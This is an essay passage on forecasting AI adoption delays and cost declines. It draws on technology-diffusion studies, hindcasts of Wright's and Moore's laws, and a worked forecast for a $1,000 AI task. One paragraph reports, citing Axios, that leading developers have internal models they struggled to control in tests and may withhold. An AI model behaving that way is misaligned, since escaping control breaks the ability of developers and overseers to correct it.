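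Adoption rates can be high even when people use a technology very little. If 60% of a company's employees each used AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, AI would be involved in only 1.5% of the company's working hours. Even if it doubled the employees' speed during that hour, the company's output would rise by 1.5%.

Economists find the same problem in older technologies. The share of people who have adopted a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the last buyers join. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that this curve no longer fits once they count how much each adopter uses the technology. Fink and colleagues estimate that after a technology arrives, developing economies use it about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. 4G is an exception, at 135%, but that figure is based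 on how many people a network covers, which is closer to access than to use.

Some businesses have already gone much further than occasional use, and Anthropic reorganised its work within months. Infobae reports that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing each line. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

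But Anthropic is an unusually favourable case because it makes the model, employs people who know how to use it, and does work that computers can often check. The 26% figure also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company's experience shows how quickly a willing employer can change, but a law firm or a hospital will probably take longer.

Businesses that have built AI into their products can change models quickly, as the rapid turnover of leading models on OpenRouter suggests. A company may therefore take years to adopt its first AI system but only weeks to switch to an improved version. A forecaster who applies the longer delay to every new model will underestimate how quickly improvements spread.

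The longest estimates of the adoption delay apply to reorganising work rather than gaining access to the technology. Brooks's estimate that software takes 20 years or more to reach mass adoption is hard to reconcile with how quickly people took up ChatGPT in its first months, but it could still be right for how long cautious organisations take to rebuild their work around AI.

### Waiting for permission or a release

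Regulators can delay a technology that buyers could otherwise afford. Companies in Japan and France bought large, efficient gas-fired power plants in 1970, but from 1975 to 1990 European rules restricted the use of natural gas to generate electricity. After that, these plants took only five years to become common in Britain, by Gross and colleagues' definition. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers in the United States could plant modified cotton, it took about ten years to reach 80% of the country's cotton land. In South Africa it reached that share in five years, partly because approval was simpler.

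Utah is phasing in permission for AI to prescribe medicines. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

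As long as a physician has to approve each prescription, the system saves less of the cost of a visit, however cheap the AI is. The stages are also short compared with those for driverless cars. If 500 patients come to no serious harm, the calculation testers use for crashes gives 95% confidence only that serious errors are rarer than about one in 167. That may be enough evidence for acne cream, but it would be far too little for a drug that can kill. Regulators who want stronger evidence will have to wait for more patients.

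A developer can also refuse to sell. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

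A withheld model has no price for outside buyers, so forecasters cannot use the rate at which prices fall to calculate when it will become affordable. Motorola's handheld phone also had no price between 1973 and 1983. The wait for a withheld AI model could be much shorter, because a competitor may match the model and sell it. Open-weight models have often trailed closed ones by a few months to a year. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone withheld their models, they might delay most buyers by about that long. A law or an agreement that bound every leading developer could delay buyers much longer.

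### The right product at the wrong time

In *Timing Technology*, Gwern argues that forecasters often foresee a product correctly but miss its date by years. The main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the Media Lab, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The lab's researchers described much of what became ordinary life in the following decades, including pocket computers, but few of them got rich from it.

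Other errors in timing varied widely in size. Eric Jackson, who followed Apple's business, expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004, but they did so a few years later. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair saw a videophone, which became a standard example of a product that nobody wanted. By 2012, Gwern's aunt was making video calls on an iPhone. Shares in the online pet shop Pets.com became worthless, but Chewy, which has the same basic business, went public in 2019 with billions of dollars in revenue.

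These cases support the claim about dates better than the claim about products. Gwern chose them after the products had succeeded, and a fair test would also count products that forecasters expected but that never arrived. For example, Concorde's backers expected a large market that never appeared. Gwern's pattern better fits driverless cars, which forecasters mostly expected too early, and cheap solar panels, which they often expected too late.

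Dates are easier to predict once a product is on sale. Golder and Tellis's statistical model, which used prices and the number of existing buyers, predicted sales takeoff with an expected average error of 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when forecasting one year ahead. But forecasters usually want to know about an AI capability before anyone sells a product based on it, when there is no sales data for such a model.

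Gwern writes mainly about start-ups, which can run out of money if customers arrive three years later than expected. A three-year error may hardly matter to a government planning how to train doctors over the next 20 years. Gwern advises investors to spread their money across many ideas and to retry ideas that failed before when conditions have changed.

Virtual reality shows why a good cost forecast may still give the wrong date. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset maker Oculus, says that someone could have built its headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. He has an interest in seeming to be the only one who noticed the opportunity. If he is right, a forecaster tracking the price of the parts could have known when a $500 headset became possible, but not when anyone would decide to make one.

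## How well past costs predict future costs

A forecaster can test a rule for predicting costs by choosing a past date, making a forecast from only the prices known by then, and comparing it with what happened next. This test, called a hindcast, is harder than fitting a curve to old data, and some formulas that fit the past very well fail it.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. Each had between 10 and 39 years of records of both cost and production. They compared six formulas:

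| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a delay | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright's law |
| Moore-type decline | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long horizons |
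| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time | Large, inconsistent errors |

Nordhaus's formula, which uses both cumulative production and time, fitted past costs well but predicted future costs badly. Cumulative production and time usually rise together, so a short record can't show how much each one matters. The fitted formula then includes chance patterns in the record as if they were real effects, a problem called overfitting.

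The choice among the other five formulas mattered little. Some technologies were much easier to predict than others, with beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium among the easiest. These differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas. A forecaster therefore gains more from looking at how erratic a technology's costs have been than from choosing between Wright's and Moore's formulas.

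Nagy and colleagues also forecast solar costs beyond their data, which ended in 2009. They expected electricity from a home system to cost 6 cents per kWh in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five. Large plants cost about two-thirds as much as home systems, so the equivalent forecast for 2020 was 4 cents, roughly their actual cost in 2019. For 2024, the same trend implies 2.6 cents, but IRENA put the world average at 4.3 cents. The forecast was too optimistic for that year, but by less than its typical error. Part of the gap is inflation, which the forecast excludes, and construction and finance had by then become most of the cost.

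### Why the two laws agree

Sahal's 1979 result explains the near tie. Suppose cost falls at a constant rate a and cumulative production grows at a constant rate g:

cost = c₀ × e^(−at)

cumulative production = z₀ × e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level z, which is t = ln(z/z₀)/g. Putting that into the first equation removes time altogether:

cost = c₀ × (z/z₀)^(−a/g)

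This is Wright's law with an exponent of a/g. When production grows exponentially, both laws therefore draw the same curve, and neither can beat the other. The figures in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* show how closely real technologies follow this pattern:

| Technology | Rate of fall in cost (a) | Growth of cumulative production (g) | a/g | Wright's exponent, measured directly |
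|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Memory chips | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Wind turbines | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The rates are logarithmic, so 0.121 means a fall of 11.4% a year. The match is worst for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly.

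Cumulative production often grows quite smoothly even when annual production is uneven, because one bad year hardly changes the total. If production grows by about 10% a year, the swings in the growth of cumulative production are less than a quarter as large as those in annual production. This makes it hard to tell the two laws apart even with good data.

### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond derived a measure of how wrong a cost forecast could be by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock. If a shock raises the cost, the next forecast starts from that higher cost and does not assume a return to the old trend line.

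Call the variance of the yearly shocks K². The forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to predict the price τ years ahead. Two things can go wrong:

1. New shocks will occur. There will be τ of them, and the variances of independent shocks add up, so they contribute τK².
2. The estimated drift will be slightly wrong. It is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m.

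Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two contributions add:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, the variance is 1.2K² after one year, 10K² after five and 100K² after 20. Future shocks and uncertainty about the true rate of decline contribute equally to the error when the forecast covers as many years as the past record. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the rate. A longer record reduces that uncertainty but not the error from future shocks.

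The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same short record. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of prices. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula matched the errors well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Longer price records made the forecasts more accurate, up to 16 years, the longest record they tested in detail.

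They also found that fast-improving technologies have more erratic costs. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the annual rate of decline. The cost of milk fell at a rate of 0.02 a year and had a K of 0.02, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at a rate of 0.84 and had a K of 0.83. So a forecaster who expects a very rapid fall should also expect a large error.

### The solar forecast of 2013

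Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, they estimated a decline of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their formula also gives ranges for the years since, shown here in 2013 dollars:

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
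| 2019 | $0.45 | $0.16 to $1.27 | $0.34 |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | $0.06 |

The forecast got the direction right, and both prices were within its range. But the 2025 price was only a quarter of the median forecast, and the formula gave about a 5% chance of a price that low. Manufacturers were selling at a loss, which explains part of the gap. Even at twice the price, modules would have cost only half the median forecast. PV Tech reports that prices then stayed fairly stable into early 2026.

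The comparison is approximate because the prices come from different series. Long price records often combine sources too, and a change of source can look like a change in trend. For example, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources and switches in 2010 to benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe.

Production was harder to forecast than cost. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely to depart from its exponential trend. They noted that if solar power kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. By the end of 2025, solar could meet about 10.5% of electricity demand, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. The extrapolation was therefore far too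 high, but solar will probably reach the agency's figure decades before 2050.

### Does output lower costs, or does time?

Anyone who uses Wright's law to predict the cost in a given year must first predict production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* avoided this problem by using actual production figures for the years being forecast. Even so, across 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a Moore-type forecast, which assumes that cost falls by a steady percentage each year. For an ordinary forecast, using time alone is therefore simpler and almost as good.

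The choice between predicting costs from output and predicting them from time matters much more if someone plans to change output. If making more units lowers their cost, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying it. If costs fall mainly because of progress elsewhere, the same purchases lower them much less. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from peacetime data, because output and time rise together and because lower costs also raise demand.

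*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War to separate the effect of cumulative production on costs from the effect of time. This was possible because wartime demand did not depend on price, and output rose sharply and then fell. For example, production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each vehicle continued to fall.

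They estimated how much of the fall in cost went with cumulative production and how much with time. Their exponents imply these learning rates after allowing for time:

| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Learning rate | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, for ships, aircraft and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of more than 500 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
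| Contract prices for broad groups of equipment | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Output and time therefore mattered about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps this conclusion. The exact shares are less certain. Different assumptions about how much factories had produced before the records began could raise time's share to about 70%, and the main estimate for contract prices is too imprecise to rule out that output had no effect. The effect of output also varied widely between products.

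"Time" here covers everything that did not depend on making more of the product, such as better methods borrowed from other industries. The study cannot separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that of research that grew along with output.

Suppose a cost falls by 10% a year and half of that fall comes from growth in cumulative production. If cumulative production grew twice as fast, the cost would fall by roughly 15% a year. If production stopped, it would fall by about 5%. A pure Moore-type forecast would give 10% in both cases, while Wright's law alone would give almost 20% in the first and zero in the second.

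### Experts and trend lines

Forecasters can also ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared structured surveys of experts with four models based on Wright's law or a Moore-type decline. They checked forecasts made at various earlier dates against actual 2019 costs for six technologies: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser (a machine that makes hydrogen from water).

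The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Their 90% ranges were much more likely to include the actual cost, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service. The experts' forecasts for 2030 also generally had narrower ranges than the models', which suggests that the experts were still too confident.

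Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, and they don't show that trend lines usually underestimate progress. The test also covered at most ten years, and forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's larger sample tended to overestimate progress slightly at long horizons.

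However, a newly demonstrated technology has little or no data for a model to use. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts may be the only source in such cases. Their answers may be more useful if the questions are easier. In a method described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, forecasters ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, then use the learning rates of similar technologies. When researchers tested the method on two kinds of solar power and onshore wind, its cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs, but three technologies are too few to establish that it works in general.

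### Where the tests are weak

The largest problem is survivorship bias. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American maize. They then measured forecast errors only for technologies already known to have become cheaper. Someone forecasting the cost of a new technology does not know whether it will fall. Even the 66 are a favourable sample, because most of the records come from published studies of falling costs.

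The sample also has little in common with AI. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are computer hardware. Many records cover only 15 or 20 years, so tests of long forecasts rely on a few technologies with unusually long records.

Farmer and Lafond's formula accounts for ordinary changes in trend, because the data included them, but a change of method can still cause a much larger error. After the 2008 break in trend, DNA sequencing in 2011 cost about 1/160 of what the trend up to 2006 implied. With a typical K for that rate of decline, the formula puts this error at more than three standard deviations.

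Forecasters can sometimes detect a break in a cost trend soon after it happens. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that learning in space launch seems to have sped up around 2010. It forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040 if the payload launched keeps growing as it has since about 2010. The forecast would be wrong if growth returned to its earlier pace.

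Costs can also reach a floor, which extending a past trend doesn't account for. Possible causes include shortages of materials and physical limits on performance (Gambhir, 2021). But forecasters can set the floor too high. Solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the minimums assumed in energy models.

Wright's law is also hard to apply because forecasters must decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on how much experience different designs and regions share. For an AI model, a forecaster could count the tokens produced by that model, its developer or the whole industry, and each count would grow at a different rate.

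### A forecast for a $1,000 task

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a developer demonstrates an AI system that does a task for $1,000, and buyers would pay $10. The price has to fall by a factor of 100. The studies of language model prices suggest a slow rate of decline of 3.4-fold a year (from purchases on OpenRouter), a middle rate of 5.3-fold (from science questions) and a fast rate of 11.7-fold (from competition mathematics). The basic lag formula gives waits of 3.8, 2.8 and 1.9 years, respectively.

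The records behind these rates all cover less than three years, so setting m to 3 slightly overstates their length. Even at m = 3, the correction (m − 1)/(m − 3) is infinite, so the records are too short to give a usable estimate of K, and the forecaster has to estimate it from other technologies. For the five fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, K was between about 0.5 and 1 times the annual rate of decline. The calculation below sets K to 0.8 times that rate and multiplies the variance by 1.9 to allow for runs of good and bad years.

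At the middle rate, the logarithm of the price falls by 1.67 a year on average and has to fall by 4.61 in total. K is 1.33, so

chance that the price is below $10 after τ years = Φ[(1.67τ − 4.61) / (1.33 × √(1.9 × (τ + τ²/3)))]

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The chance is 50% after 2.8 years and 71% after five. The table gives the date when it reaches 50%, and the dates when it reaches 25% and 75%:

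| Annual factor of decline | 50% chance | 25% to 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Late 2030 | Spring 2029 to mid-2034 |
| 5.3 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 to late 2032 |
| 11.7 | Late 2028 | Start of 2028 to spring 2031 |

A wider range is much less informative because, at the middle rate, the chance reaches 10% in early 2028 but does not reach 90% until about 2048. With only three years of data, the formula gives a 6% chance that the recorded price fall was luck rather than a real trend. That seems too high, since several studies found falling prices on different benchmarks and over different periods.

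The AI rates are faster than any in the historical data. DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest in the sample, became cheaper by a factor of 2.3 a year, so using its volatility as a guide to AI is a guess. Mid-2028 to late 2032 is a reasonable range for planning. It includes the central dates for all three rates, but there is a substantial chance that the actual date will be earlier or later.

If the price fell as fast as the price of matching the early o3's best score on ARC-AGI-1, it would fall a hundredfold in about a year. But it could also stall partway, as the price of matching GPT-4's science score did.

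Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. The starting point is the middle rate without the random shocks:

| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years |
| Starting cost of $2,000 | 3.2 years |
| Threshold of $1 | 4.1 years |
| Price falls 40-fold a year | 1.2 years |
| Price falls 3.4-fold a year | 3.8 years |
| Price falls 1.7-fold a year | 8.7 years |
| $5 of the cost never falls | 3.2 years |
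| $9 of the cost never falls | 4.1 years |
| $10 of the cost never falls | The price never reaches $10 |

As with the basic lag formula, the rate of decline has the largest effect on the wait, unless there is a cost floor close to the threshold. Published estimates of the rate include 40-fold and 1.7-fold a year, and the wait is seven times as long at the slower rate. Forecasters therefore gain more from finding the right rate for the capability than from estimating today's cost exactly.

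A longer record would remove only some of the uncertainty. With ten years of data at the middle rate, the date when the chance reaches 75% would move from late 2032 to autumn 2031. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from future shocks.

### When the $10 includes a person's time

The threshold may also have to cover checking. At $120 an hour, $10 pays for five minutes of a person's time. Rearranging the formula for the cost of an accepted result gives

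highest affordable price per attempt = threshold × success rate − cost of one review

With the middle rate and a starting cost of $1,000 per attempt, the waits are:

| Success rate | Review per attempt | Left to pay for each attempt | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | $10.00 | 2.8 years |
| 100% | 3 minutes | $4.00 | 3.3 years |
| 80% | 3 minutes | $2.00 | 3.7 years |
| 65% | 3 minutes | $0.50 | 4.6 years |
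| 60% | 3 minutes | Nothing | Never, at any AI price |
| 100% | 5 minutes | Nothing | Never, at any AI price |

A short review of reliable work adds only about six months to the wait, because prices fall so quickly. Where no money is left for the AI, the forecast depends on the success rate and the length of the review, and hindcasts of cost don't test predictions of either. At a 60% success rate, cutting the review from three minutes to one would leave $4 for each attempt and bring the wait back to 3.3 years.
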